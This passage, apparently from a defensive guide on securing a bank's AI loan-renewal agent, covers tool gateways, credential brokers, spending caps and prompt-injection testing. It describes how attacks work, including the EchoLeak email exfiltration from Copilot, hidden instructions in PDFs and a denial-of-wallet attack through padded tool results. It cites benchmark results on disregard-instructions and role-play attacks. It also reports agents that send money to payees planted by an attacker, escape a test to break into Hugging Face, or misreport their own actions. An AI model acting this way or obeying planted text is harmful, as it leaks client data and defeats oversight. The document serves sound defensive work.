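FINOS suggests a separate store for each area of access, a blunt but dependable remedy. The loan agent would then search the lending store and have no connection to the others. If the source systems have very many permission levels, FINOS allows a firm to merge them into a few broader tiers, as long as the essential restrictions remain. A separate store for each of 4,800 borrowers would be hard to maintain, so the bank might use separate stores for departments and tags for clients.

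An agent can infer confidential information by combining records it is allowed to read. For example, it could infer a takeover from a meeting calendar, a list of visitors and requests for new credit, even if the takeover appears in none of them. Surapani and colleagues compare this with an old problem in databases, where people recovered protected facts through a series of harmless-looking queries. They find no settled solution for agents, but the candidates include caps on queries, human approval for sensitive conclusions, and labels that follow data through a task.

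The agent's memory needs the same separation. If the agent saves a note during the furniture maker's renewal and a later search finds it during a competitor's, data have crossed between clients without any query to the loan system. A planted instruction saved in a note can also reach another client's renewal this way. The bank should store notes under the borrower's identifier, require the borrower's access token to read them, and start each renewal with an empty input. A lesson that applies to every client, such as which accounting software puts last year's figures first, can go into the agent's standing instructions once a person has written it up without client details.

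### Credentials the model never sees

If a password appears anywhere in the model's input, an attacker can use a planted instruction to extract it and then use it without the agent. FINOS's entry on credential protection, MI-23, is meant to keep passwords and keys out of everything the agent can read. The firm stores them in a vault on a separate part of the network, builds the agent's software environment without embedded keys, and removes credentials from configuration files and system settings that the agent might open.

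When the model asks for a repayment history, the tool gateway receives the query and requests access from a credential broker. The broker confirms the agent's identity, checks that the request fits the task, and issues a short-lived access token. The gateway attaches the token to the query and returns only the loan system's answer to the model. The agent's software can therefore use the token without its text ever entering the model's input.

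The agent must prove its identity to the broker before it has any credential. Surapani and colleagues solve this problem by giving the software a basic identity that only identifies it. The software gets the right to act later, after a check of the user and the request, because otherwise the first credential would give access to everything.

A broker prevents the theft of credentials but not their misuse, because a misled agent can still make any query that its token allows. The broker also adds delay, and FINOS warns that older systems can be hard to connect. A loan system from the 1990s may accept only one shared password for all queries. The bank can put a small service in front of that system to check the access token and supply the password without revealing it to the agent. Attempts to find credentials are often visible in the logs, for example when an agent that prepares loan renewals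 starts to open configuration files.

### EchoLeak and the way out

Limits on where data can go are the last barrier against a leak, and EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how they can fail. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their firm's material. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) sets out the findings of Aim Labs, the research group that discovered the flaw. An outsider only had to send an email containing instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering an employee, the instructions could make its reply carry internal data out of the firm without the employee clicking on anything.

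Anything in Copilot's input was exposed, including the chat history and whatever Copilot had fetched from the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and Teams conversations. Copilot did not separate outside text from internal text, so a stranger's email could direct what the model did with privileged data. Aim Labs called this an "LLM scope violation". Microsoft's filter for injected prompts also missed the email, and its list of approved destinations included a Microsoft service that could pass the data on.

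Aim Labs had found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it privately. According to Reddy and Gujral (2025) in *EchoLeak*, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June. Customers did not have to do anything, and Microsoft told Aim Labs that none had been affected. Reddy and Gujral write that the changes included stripping certain links and images from incoming external content and, reportedly, an option to stop Copilot from accessing external messages in some contexts.

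Copilot stayed within the employee's permissions in this attack, so limiting an agent to its user's permissions would not have stopped it. Aim Labs knew of no administrator setting that could have prevented the attack. Giving Copilot access to less data could still have reduced what an attacker could steal. Microsoft (2025) notes that such attacks rely on the application having the same access as its user, and recommends finer-grained permissions and sensitivity labels that keep marked files away from Copilot.

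Microsoft also uses fixed rules to block known ways of sending data out. Allowing only approved destinations can still leave a gap. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an assistant that works with a user's files, could send data only to approved sites, but researchers still found a way to get data out because Anthropic's own site was on the list. The loan agent also has to connect to its model provider. The bank can restrict that connection to the bank's own account, turn off image loading in the program that displays memos, and let the email tool send messages only to the address in the borrower's file.

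### The renewal with a one-hour token

When the analyst starts the furniture maker's renewal, the broker checks the renewal queue, the analyst's rights and the agent's role. It then issues a read-only token for that borrower's file alone, valid for an hour. The agent opens the accounts and reads the hidden text, an instruction to request the competitor's file. If the model follows it, the loan system checks the request against the token and returns nothing, because the token is for a different borrower.

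An empty result is safer here than an "access denied" message, which would confirm that the competitor banks there. The system should still log the refusal, along with the document the agent had just read. A renewal agent has little reason to request another borrower's file, so a single such entry may be the first sign that someone has tampered with a PDF.

The furniture maker's own file remains exposed. The email would go to the furniture maker, but the file also holds information the bank has never told its client, including the internal risk grade, the analyst's doubts about the owner's son, and perhaps the lowest interest rate the bank would accept. It may also include a guarantor's personal finances. A hidden instruction could make the agent put any of this into its request for a missing tax return. The bank could reduce the risk by writing such emails in a fresh session that receives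 only the list of missing papers.

The bank should not assume that access control prevents all leaks. *DelegateGuard* cites tests called OMNI-LEAK, which found leakage between cooperating agents despite access control.

### What the limits cost

A credit analyst sometimes has good reason to look beyond one borrower. For example, a furniture maker's parent company may guarantee its loan, and the furniture maker's owner may run a timber business that also owes the bank money. An agent whose access token covers only the furniture maker's file will find nothing when it searches for the parent's accounts. If the agent concludes from this that no guarantee exists, the security control will have caused a false statement in the credit memo.

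The bank can lower this risk by building the token from its own records of connected borrowers, so that the token for a renewal covers the company, its parent and its guarantors. This widens T from one file to perhaps four, still far fewer than the analyst's 60. The bank can also add a note to the memo when the loan system rejects a query, so that the officer knows to look into it without anything being revealed to the borrower.

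Time limits cause smaller problems. A one-hour token may expire halfway through a large file, and the agent needs a new token when the borrower sends the missing tax return three days later. The bank could ask an analyst to approve each renewal, but Surapani and colleagues warn that too many requests cause fatigue and lead users to grant broad, lasting approvals, which restore the access the limits were meant to remove.

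Over-restriction is often hard to see because an agent that lacks data may still write a fluent memo. The clearest measure is the false alarm rate, which here means the share of legitimate queries that the limits refuse. The bank can estimate it by having analysts review a sample of refusals. If 30 of 50 refused queries concerned a parent company or guarantor, the token is too narrow. Other signs are memos with thin sections on group debt and analysts pasting records into the agent's input, which bypasses every permission described above.

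In the worst case, staff stop using the approved agent. Surapani and colleagues observe that heavy governance drives people to build hidden agents with shared keys and no recorded owner. They suggest making registration easy and narrow credentials quick to obtain, so that the approved route is the more convenient one. For the loan agent, an analyst with a complicated borrower should be able to get a wider token in minutes, with the reason logged, and the extra access should expire when the renewal is complete.

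## Restricting tool calls

The access token limits the loan agent to the furniture maker's file, but the agent could still send that file to the wrong address, email the borrower thirty times, or propose a credit limit before it has calculated coverage. To prevent this, the bank has to limit which tools the agent may call, with what values, how often and in what order.

### Why the limit belongs outside the model

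The bank could put a rule in the agent's standing instructions, such as "email only the borrower's address on file". The model would usually follow it, but the rule is only more text in its input. FINOS calls a policy held only in the prompt "guidance, not enforcement", and *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls it a "Pretty Please" request.

*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested how well written rules restrain a simulated agent built on a strong commercial model. The agent received requests that invited it to break rules such as a cap on transfers. Without the rules in its prompt, it carried out a forbidden call in more than 98% of these cases. With them, the share fell to 13–15%, but the agent also refused about 9% of legitimate requests. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports a weaker effect. Written rules cut violations from 286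 to 122 of 300 risky cases, though the test withheld some facts the agents needed to apply the rules. Written rules are worth having because they reduce the number of bad calls that reach the gateway, but a bank can't rely on them to stop any particular call.

An agent's tools may not stop an action that breaks policy. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied a simulated airline agent whose tools carry out any well-formed request, including the cancellation of a booking that the airline's policy says cannot be cancelled. In 78% of the agent's failures, the database ended up wrong and no tool reported an error. A bank's loan system could have the same weakness if its designers expected trained staff to use it. The system might check that a new limit is a number but rely on the employee to know whether policy allows that limit.

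The checks therefore belong in the tool gateway, which FINOS calls the tool manager. Under MI-18, FINOS's entry on agent privileges, the gateway checks each requested operation against the agent's identity and role before it runs.

This works only if the agent cannot bypass the gateway. If the bank also let the agent write and run small programs, say to tidy up spreadsheets, one of those programs could send an email without going through the gateway. In that case, MI-18 enforces the limit in the operating system, which stops the agent from starting any program directly. A small piece of software called a broker starts programs for the agent, but only those on a list that gives each program's full path and the arguments it may take.

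A list of allowed command names is too loose, because the same command can be safe or destructive depending on the values passed to it. For example, "rm -rf ./build" deletes one folder, while "rm -rf /" tries to delete the whole disk, so the broker has to check the values too. FINOS also keeps interpreters such as Python off the list, because they run whatever code they receive. Code that the model writes should run in a sandbox, a sealed environment with no credentials and, by default, no network access. Its output should come back as a proposal for a separate step to apply. The loan agent needs no commands, so the bank can give it none.

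### One call through the gateway

When the loan agent has finished its analysis, it calls a tool named "propose limit" with the furniture maker's identifier, an amount of $2 million and an expiry date. The gateway makes five checks:

1. **Identity.** The access token must show which agent is calling, for which analyst and in which renewal.
2. **Tool.** "Propose limit" must be on the list of tools for renewals.
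3. **Parameters.** The identifier must match the borrower in this case, the amount must be a positive number, and the date must fall within the next thirteen months. An unexpected extra field fails the check.
4. **Business limit.** The amount must not exceed the current line of $2 million. The gateway holds a larger proposal for a senior analyst.
5. **Order.** The gateway's own record must show that the coverage calculation has already run in this case.

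The gateway then allows the call, holds it for human approval, or refuses it. After an approval, according to *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026), the gateway cleans up the parameters if necessary, runs the tool, removes anything from the result that the agent should not see, updates its counts and logs the outcome. It logs the decision earlier and separately, so there is also a record of refused calls.

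The software should check some bans before the ordinary rules. *Agentao* (2026), which also sorts calls into three outcomes, describes software that can apply hard safety checks first so that a broader permission cannot override them. If someone at the bank later grants renewal agents "all lending tools", the ban on booking limits should still apply.

The gateway also needs reliable facts. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) built a gateway that takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages, never from the agent's statements. A hidden sentence in a PDF saying that the credit officer has approved an increase might mislead the model, but the gateway would not record an approval.

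The wording of a rule determines what happens when a fact is missing. If the fraud lookup fails, "refuse the email if the borrower has a fraud flag" lets the email through, while "send the email only if the fraud check is clear" stops it. Yu and colleagues prefer the second form for rules about confirmation and authorization. A similar choice arises when the gateway itself fails. Reddy and colleagues let a call proceed if their check crashed, to avoid blocking good work, whereas FINOS wants everything refused if operating-system controls are unavailable. Refusal is better for emails and credit proposals, since a renewal can usually wait an hour.

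It is less clear how much the gateway should tell the agent about a refusal. Yu and colleagues' system returns the rule and the policy clause behind it, so that the agent can find a permitted way to finish the task. FINOS advises short messages for refused commands, because an agent under an attacker's influence can keep trying variations and learn the policy from the replies. The bank could explain a badly formatted date in full, say only "refused" for a wrong recipient, and log the complete reason.

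### The kinds of limit

MI-19, FINOS's entry on tool chains, recommends a list of suitable tools for each type of task. An account inquiry, for example, should use only tools that read data. The list can also change during a task, so that an agent handling a loan renewal has no email tool while it reads the borrower's PDFs.

Narrow tools make the rest of the policy easier to write. A general database tool accepts any query the model writes, so the gateway would have to work out what each query does. A tool that returns one borrower's repayment history takes little more than an identifier, so its calls are easier to check. But a list of permitted tools is not enough on its own. In the tests by Shang and colleagues, every violation used a permitted tool with a forbidden value or record, or in the wrong circumstances.

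FINOS's scheme for restricting command parameters works equally well for business tools. It fixes each argument to one value, limits it to a set or range, or forbids it. The gateway should also check combinations of arguments, since policy might allow a $2 million limit and a five-year term separately but not together.

Sequence rules control the order of calls. FINOS suggests templates for approved workflows, or a state machine, which is software that records the stage a case has reached and allows only that stage's calls. Separation of duties divides a risky process so that no single agent can complete it. AWS recommends the banking practice of maker-checker, in which one party prepares an action and another confirms it. Two agents running the same model on the same PDF would be a weak version of this, so there is good reason to have a person check a credit limit.

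MI-18 also calls for permissions to expire, as the one-hour access token does. An approval can be even shorter-lived. Yu and colleagues make each one valid for a single attempt, so if an analyst approves an email and it fails to send, the agent needs a new approval before it tries again, possibly with different text.

Tools that agents reach through MCP raise the further problem of who runs the server. MI-20 offers three tiers of control.

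| Tier | Suggested use | How agents connect | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First deployments, coding assistants | Through one central proxy, to approved servers only | Security review of each server; a person approves actions before they run |
| 2 | Production systems of moderate risk | Through the same proxy | Monitoring and alerts replace the person's approval; logs identify the user and agent |
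| 3 | High-risk transactions, full autonomy, many agents | Many agents to many servers | Full vetting of suppliers, signed data, mutual authentication, separated networks |

Moving from tier 1 to tier 2 needs the most care because it removes the person who would have noticed an odd request. The loan agent fits tier 2, as long as the gateway still holds unusual emails. FINOS warns that a central proxy can become a single point of failure, so analysts need to be able to prepare renewals without it.

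### How well fixed rules work

In the airline simulation, Reddy and colleagues added four fixed rules that could block calls to the tools that change bookings. The share of successful trials rose from 29.6% to 42.0% with a small model, and a repeat with three times as many trials gave almost the same gain. Success rose because the agent could often still find a permitted solution after a call was blocked. Similar rules brought no benefit in a retail simulation whose tools already enforced their own conditions.

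Yu and colleagues tested their gateway on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a public test environment for prompt injection. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 46.5% to zero over 288 attempts. The agent still tried to make the attacker's call in 122 of those attempts, and the gateway refused every time. When there was no attack, the agent completed 70.8% of its tasks with the gateway and 79.2% without it, but the size of that loss is uncertain because there were only 16 different tasks. The gateway also refused a payment for a genuine bill whose account number appeared only in the bill.

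These results depend on correct rules, and rules are easy to get wrong. When Reddy and colleagues audited the calls that their candidate rules had blocked, the cancellation rule was right in all 161 cases, but a baggage rule was right in only 2 of 42. Even when a rule correctly blocks a call, the agent may still fail the task. On one task, the same rule repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed in all five trials.

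Using a model to turn the bank's written policy into gateway rules would save work but add errors. Yu and colleagues found that, without further checks, 8 of 14 rules produced this way for the airline and 3 of 5 for a retailer could not function. One retail rule required customers to prove their identity before the agent used any tool, including the tools that establish identity. Simple automated tests caught such faults. The team also replayed recorded conversations to find rules that ran but were wrong. One rule refused 47 of 49 payment requests in conversations where the agent had done its task correctly. The loan bank could replay a quarter's 1,200 renewals the same way before switching a rule on.

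### Caps on calls and spending

A denial-of-wallet attack runs up the victim's costs. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, studied a version that works through tool calls. The attacker controls the results of one tool the victim already uses and makes it return a plausible but heavily padded page, with a suggestion to request the next page. Because the agent's software keeps earlier results in the input, the victim pays for the padding again each time the model runs.

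If the model runs N times, starts with P tokens of input and receives T tokens from each tool result, the total input is:

N × P + T × N(N − 1)/2

Suppose the loan agent starts with 3,000 tokens, each result adds 2,000, and the model runs 40 times. It processes 1.68 million tokens, which would cost about $5 at an assumed price of $3 per million. If padding raises each result to 20,000 tokens, the 40 runs process 15.7 million tokens and cost about $47. A cap on calls therefore limits spending only loosely. *Token Budgets* (2026), a catalogue of 63 cases in which agents overran their budgets, makes the same point about several popular agent frameworks.

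Zhang and colleagues ran 243 sessions, with and without attacks, on six model families. In the most extreme session, the total input was 14,293 times the size of the first input. They could price 69 attack sessions, including some on additional models, and 51 of these cost more than $0.10. The most expensive cost $3.404, while the most expensive of nine ordinary sessions, which used a different task, cost $0.025. These sums are small for one session, but a bank that runs hundreds of agents without a cap could lose much more.

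The team then tested limits on input size, sudden growth in the input, tool calls and cost, all applied together. The limits stopped all 41 recorded attacks in replay at each of three levels of strictness. In live tests the limits blocked 23 of 25 attacks, and the model provider's own size limit ended the other two.

In one test, however, the middle setting's cap of five consecutive rounds of tool use interrupted all 60 legitimate workflows, which needed eight to twelve steps. Applying the cap only when the retained text was growing removed these interruptions and still stopped the recorded attacks, although the separate $0.10 cost limit ended 7 of the 60 workflows. The loan agent typically makes 25 calls, so a bank that copied the middle setting's total limit of 15 calls would stop nearly every renewal. The bank should base its caps on the records of finished cases.

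Few tool developers seem to provide such limits themselves. Zhang and colleagues read the code of 95 randomly chosen public MCP projects and found at least one of the four safeguards in 17 of them and a cost limit in only one.

An agent can also incur large charges without an attacker. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes a case from a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant. An agent at a global financial-services provider was reconciling a ledger that contained a corrupted empty value, and the tool it called to reformat the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the entry, making more than 15,000 calls in under an hour, which resulted in about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live transactions. The account is third-hand, and the firm is unnamed. At that rate, a cap of 40 calls would have stopped the agent in about ten seconds.

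If the software adds up usage only after each call, one large call can exceed the budget. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes software that reserves the most a call could use, makes the call, and then records what it actually used. Reservations also help when calls run at the same time. Without them, two calls could each see that one email is left in the allowance, and both emails would go out.

### A policy for the loan agent

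The bank's policy for one renewal could be as short as this:

1. The agent may query account records, search documents, calculate coverage, draft the memo, propose a limit and email the borrower. It has no tool for booking a limit.
2. Emails go only to the borrower's address on file.
3. A standard request for missing papers goes out at once. The gateway holds any other text, and any attachment, until the analyst approves it.
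4. The agent may send at most 3 emails per case.
5. The agent may make at most 40 tool calls per case, including refused ones. After that the run ends and the analyst takes over.
6. The agent may propose a limit only after it has calculated coverage.
7. Permissions end after one hour, and model costs may not exceed $10 per case.
8. The gateway refuses any call that it cannot check.

Three emails from the furniture maker's renewal show how the policy works.

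| Call | What the gateway finds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A standard request for last year's tax return, to the address on file | First email, nineteenth call, standard text | Allowed |
| A question to the same address about why two stock figures in the accounts differ | Correct recipient, but free text | Held for the analyst |
| The standard request, sent to an "accountant's new address" that appears in the PDF | Recipient does not match the file | Refused and logged |

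The bank could have built an email tool with no recipient field, which would make the third call impossible. Keeping the field and checking it is useful, though, because a strange address in the log may reveal that someone has tampered with a PDF. By contrast, the agent never has a legitimate reason to book a limit, so the gateway has no function to run if the model requests it.

The recipient rule works only if the address on file is correct. An attacker who cannot redirect the agent may instead write to the bank asking it to change the borrower's contact details. The agent should not be able to change these details, and staff should confirm any change by phoning the borrower on a number they already hold.

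### Harm within the limits

The agent can do damage without breaking any of the eight rules. If it takes last year's income from the wrong column, it proposes to renew the full $2 million although the borrower's coverage is too low. The gateway allows the proposal because the calculation came first, the amount is within the current line and the identifier is correct. None of the rules specifies which year's income the agent should use.

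The banking test produced a similar result with an attacker involved. The gateway built by Yu and colleagues permitted payments to anyone in the account's transaction history. In 8 of the 288 attack attempts, the agent responded to the planted instruction by sending money to one of these payees. With a second model, this happened in 11 of 140 attempts, and the payments totalled $41,250. Of that, $40,000 went out in four payments of $10,000 during a task in which the user had only asked a question.

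A series of payments can exceed a spending limit even when each payment looks acceptable. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that may spend $100 at a time and $250 a day. Three purchases of $90 are each within the first limit, but their $270 total exceeds the second. A check that considers each purchase alone cannot detect this, however accurate it is. The gateway has to add each proposed amount to a running total before it allows or refuses the purchase. In an example from *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026), an agent with a daily limit of 500 transfers 350 and then attempts to transfer another 300. The software refuses the second transfer because the total would be 650.

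A running total is useful only if it is kept for the right person or case. The loan gateway should count emails per renewal. If it counted them per run, an analyst who restarted a renewal twice would unknowingly let the agent send nine emails instead of three. Credit increases should be counted across the whole group of connected borrowers, or the furniture maker's owner could get one increase through the furniture company and another through the timber business. Kurady and colleagues warn that aliases and multiple accounts defeat a total because the software adds up the wrong events. When the history is incomplete, the method in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) returns "unknown" instead of treating the action as allowed, and the bank could hold such calls.

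A total can also change after the check. In another example from Kurady and colleagues, any account at an insurer with past losses above $250,000 must go to a manager. The first document shows $210,000, so the account passes. A later document adds $75,000, but the system doesn't repeat the check and the insurer issues an automatic quote. The loan bank should recalculate a borrower's total debt when the officer books the limit, even if the gateway checked it when the agent made the proposal.

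Some faults show up only in the total across cases. At 400 renewals a month, the bank handles about 20 each working day. If a faulty update made the agent ask every borrower for the same tax return three times, it would send 60 emails a day without exceeding the limit for any single case. If the department usually sends about 20 emails a day, a daily ceiling of 40 across all cases would reveal the fault on the first afternoon. The gateway should then hold further emails instead of refusing them, because they may be legitimate requests on a busy day.

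## Testing for prompt injection

The bank assumed when it set the loan agent's limits that a planted instruction will sometimes work. An injection test measures how often planted instructions work and whether the limits then stop the harm. The bank plants test instructions in a copy of the workflow, runs renewals through it, and checks what happened to the records. The main measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden result.

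### Running the test

The bank first lists the outcomes it forbids, each defined precisely enough for a program or an auditor to check. "The agent must resist manipulation" is too vague, because two people could review the same run and disagree about whether the agent complied. The bank can draw more precise outcomes from the workflow map.

| Forbidden outcome | Where the bank looks for it |
|---|---|
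| Another client's data leave the bank | Outgoing test mail, with its attachments, and the log of web requests |
| An email goes to an address that is not on file | Outgoing test mail |
| The borrower learns its internal risk grade | The text of emails to the borrower |
| The memo reports a broken covenant as met | The saved memo, compared with the known ratio |
| The memo leaves out the auditor's doubts | The saved memo |
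| The agent proposes a limit that the accounts do not support | The list of proposals in the test loan system |

The bank then plants test instructions in every channel that an outsider can write to. For the loan agent, these are the PDFs, the emails, the fields that borrowers fill in online, the clauses that their lawyers drafted, and last year's memo. Each channel needs its own test because an agent that ignores instructions in PDFs may still follow them in emails, where different software extracts the text and may label it differently in the model's input. The form of the instructions should also vary. Some can be direct orders, while others can be written as routine checklist items or as records of approvals that never happened.

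Each test runs a whole renewal, because an instruction the agent reads at step three may have no effect until it writes an email at step twenty. A test that plants text in a memo must also include the next year's renewal.

The test copy needs invented borrowers and working tools. If the email tool only returned a prepared "sent" message, the bank would learn that the agent tried to send a file but not whether it would have succeeded. The copy should use the same model version, gateway rules and PDF software as the live system. Its credentials should work nowhere else, and it should have no route to live systems, because the agent that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from a test.

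The agent's own account of a run is poor evidence. It may report that it ignored a suspicious instruction after it has already sent the email, or report an email as sent when the gateway refused it. The records settle both cases. They don't show why something happened, however, and a memo with the wrong income figure may be an ordinary mistake in a file that also contains hidden text. For this reason Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, define success as a product:

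success = A × M

A is 1 if the planted text affected the run, and M is 1 if the run achieved the attacker's goal. Otherwise each is 0. The bank can estimate A by running the same file several times without the planted text. If the memo gets the covenant wrong just as often without that text, the error belongs under the tests for ordinary mistakes.

Counting the attempts that a control stopped is also useful. In Yu and colleagues' banking tests, reporting only an attack success rate of zero would have hidden how often the agent tried to make the attacker's call and only the gateway stopped it.

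An agent that refuses everything would pass all of these tests, so the set must also include legitimate renewals to measure the false alarm rate. The most informative renewals look a little like attacks. For example, the furniture maker's loan agreement may require the bank to calculate coverage on the average income of two years. The agent should follow this term, even though the borrower's lawyers wrote it.

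Published tests have tended to omit such cases. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 78 papers in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* and found that existing benchmarks mostly use tasks that the user's request specifies in full. A defence can do well on those tasks by making the agent ignore the material it reads, but a loan agent that did so would be useless. Wang and colleagues built a benchmark of tasks in which the right action depends on the material, and tried eight defences on it. None protected the agent well while keeping it both useful and fast, and some raised the cost of a task to as much as three times the original.

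A model's output varies, so the bank should run each test several times. FINOS warns that faults can appear in one run and vanish in the next, which makes it hard to tell whether a change to the system fixed anything. The bank should also repeat the tests after any change to the model, the standing instructions, the tools, the gateway's rules or the software that reads PDFs. Some providers let customers stay on a fixed version of a model, but FINOS notes that a provider may also alter hidden instructions or default settings. Running a small set of tests every month, even when the bank has changed nothing, could reveal such changes.

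### FinVault

Public tests have moved towards this procedure over the past two years. Most tests before AgentDojo (2024) used fixed prompts. AgentDojo, which supplied the banking tasks for Yu and colleagues, was an early environment in which agents used simulated tools over several steps and encountered text planted to divert them.

*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a finance benchmark published in January 2026, has 31 scenarios built from regulatory cases, including approving personal loans, reviewing cross-border payments and assessing insurance claims. Each scenario has permission checks, an audit log and a database that the agent can change. Each also has three to five vulnerabilities, which are specific ways for the agent to break the rules, for a total of 107. About a third are breaches of regulation and more than a quarter are fraudulent approvals. The others are bypassed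 permissions, leaks of information and actions hidden from the audit log.

Compliance specialists and security researchers wrote the first attack for each vulnerability. Language models then produced variants, which security experts checked. The set contains 856 attacks (eight techniques for each of the 107 vulnerabilities) and 107 legitimate requests. The software counts an attack as successful only if the agent's actions trigger one of the vulnerabilities.

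| Model | Average attack success | Vulnerabilities that at least one technique broke |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 85.98% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 42.3% | 81.31% |
| GPT-4o | 37.6% | 71.03% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 35.6% | 76.64% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 27.05% | 57.94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.6% | 55.14% |
| Gemini-Flash-Preview | 23.6% | 53.27% |
| GLM-4.7 | 16.5% | 41.12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.4% | 20.56% |
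| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7% | 26.17% |

In the last two rows, Claude Haiku 4.5 has a lower average than Sonnet even though attackers broke more of its vulnerabilities, because each broken vulnerability gave way to fewer techniques on average. Converted to counts, the percentages show that 63 of the 856 attacks succeeded against Sonnet. They were spread over 22 vulnerabilities, or about three of the eight techniques for each. Only 57 attacks succeeded against Haiku, but they were spread over 28 vulnerabilities, or about two techniques for each.

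Which model is safer depends on the attacker. An attacker who has one try and doesn't know which technique to use would do slightly better against Sonnet, while one who can try all eight would find more that work against Haiku. A borrower who can send revised accounts, follow-up emails and another PDF next year is closer to the second attacker, so a bank should report both figures.

Yang and colleagues suggest that attacks on the Claude models had low success rates because these models separate the system's instructions from the user's input more strictly and tend to ask for clarification instead of acting on an ambiguous request. The choice of technique mattered much more for some models than for others. A request to disregard earlier instructions succeeded 64.5% of the time against Qwen3-Max and 3.7% against Haiku. Role-playing was among the most effective techniques against most models,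 but Sonnet was weakest against requests that escalated gradually, which succeeded 14.0% of the time.

Credit and lending was one of the safer areas, with attacks succeeding 2.7% of the time against both Claude models, whereas attacks on insurance tasks succeeded up to 65.2% of the time. Yang and colleagues think this is because credit decisions follow numerical thresholds and insurance claims leave more to judgement. That is plausible, but they list insurance claim review and suspicious transaction analysis under credit, so the comparison offers lenders little reassurance.

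A larger limitation for the loan agent is that FinVault's attacks arrive as user requests, so they resemble what a dishonest analyst would do more than what a dishonest borrower would do. Only 214 of the 856 attacks count as prompt injection. Another 428 are jailbreaks, which try to bypass a model's safety training, and the other 214 rely on claimed authority or emotional pressure. About 51% of the injection attacks succeeded against Qwen3-Max and 5.6% against Haiku. The tested models are also old now, and the attack success rate gives a trivial breach the same weight as a ruinous one. FinVault is more useful to a bank as a template for its own tests than as a guide to which model to buy.

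### Guard models and false alarms

Yang and colleagues also tested three guard models, which classify a request as safe or unsafe before the agent acts. The last column below shows how many false alarms each model would raise per month, based on its false alarm rate, if it checked each of the bank's 400 monthly renewals once.

| Guard model | Attacks detected | False alarm rate | Legitimate renewals flagged per month |
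|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 61.10% | 29.91% | About 120 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 37.38% | 43.93% | About 176 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 22.07% | 12.15% | About 49 |

Llama Guard 3 flagged legitimate requests more often than attacks, so its warnings were misleading here. Yang and colleagues consider Llama Guard 4 the most practical of the three. But if one renewal in 400 contained an attack, Llama Guard 4 would miss nearly four in ten attacks and flag about 119 honest borrowers each month, so many that analysts would soon stop reading the warnings.

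These guards are poorly suited to the task. Zhao and colleagues point out that classifiers such as Llama Guard look for harmful content and don't restrict tool calls. A sentence asking the agent to attach a client's file to an email contains nothing harmful in itself. The results are therefore evidence against using a general content filter as a bank's main defence, but they don't show how well a filter trained on the bank's own cases would work.

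### Indirect injection in LivePI

LivePI, which Zhao and colleagues released in May 2026, is closer to the loan agent's situation because its attacks are in material the agent reads. The researchers installed OpenClaw, an AI agent with access to a user's files and accounts, on a real virtual machine. The agent had working test accounts for email and three chat services, a web browser, local files, and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance.

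Each attack combined one of seven channels, one of twelve techniques and one of five goals, such as forwarding a summary of private emails to a stranger or transferring cryptocurrency. Of the 420 combinations, 169 were feasible. A language model judged each run. Where the goal had a concrete effect, Zhao and colleagues also inspected the outgoing mail, the transaction records or the security settings. The judge came from the same family as one of the models under test, which could have biased it.

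| Channel | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chats | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local documents | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Code repositories | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public web page | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

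Email and local documents are the channels that matter most for loan renewals, and the choice of model made a large difference there. Planted text in a local document worked half the time against GLM-5 and never against Claude Opus 4.6.

The choice of model made no difference in group chats. Zhao and colleagues traced this to OpenClaw's software, which labelled tool results correctly but put messages from any group member in the part of the input meant for the user's own requests. The attacks worked even from an account that had no permission to message the agent directly. A bank could make the same mistake by passing a borrower's email to the model as though the analyst had typed it, and a better model would not reliably correct this.

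The group chat results also show why an overall average can mislead. Against Opus, 18 of the 169 attacks succeeded, 15 of them in group chats. Without that channel, the attack success rate would have been 1.9% instead of 10.7%. An overall rate depends on how many cases of each kind the testers included, so a bank should set its requirements for each channel separately.

Zhao and colleagues then added a defence with two layers. The first scans incoming text for patterns typical of injection, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions. The second works like the loan agent's gateway, but its fixed rules also take the first layer's findings into account. The team added seven rules for this set-up to the built-in ones, for example to protect the wallet's credentials.

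The defence cut the attack success rate from 27.2% to zero with GPT-5.3-Codex, the only model tested with it. On 123 ordinary tasks, the agent made 899 tool calls, of which the defence held eight and blocked one, or 1% in total. If the loan agent makes 25 calls for each of 400 monthly renewals, the same rate would mean about 100 interruptions a month, or five each working day, which the analysts could handle.

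The figure of zero has limits, some of which Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. They designed the rules for the kinds of attack in the test, and their custom rules didn't cover many of the tools in the ordinary tasks. Calls held for review were also counted as stopped, though a tired analyst at a bank might approve them.

### What the developers report for current models

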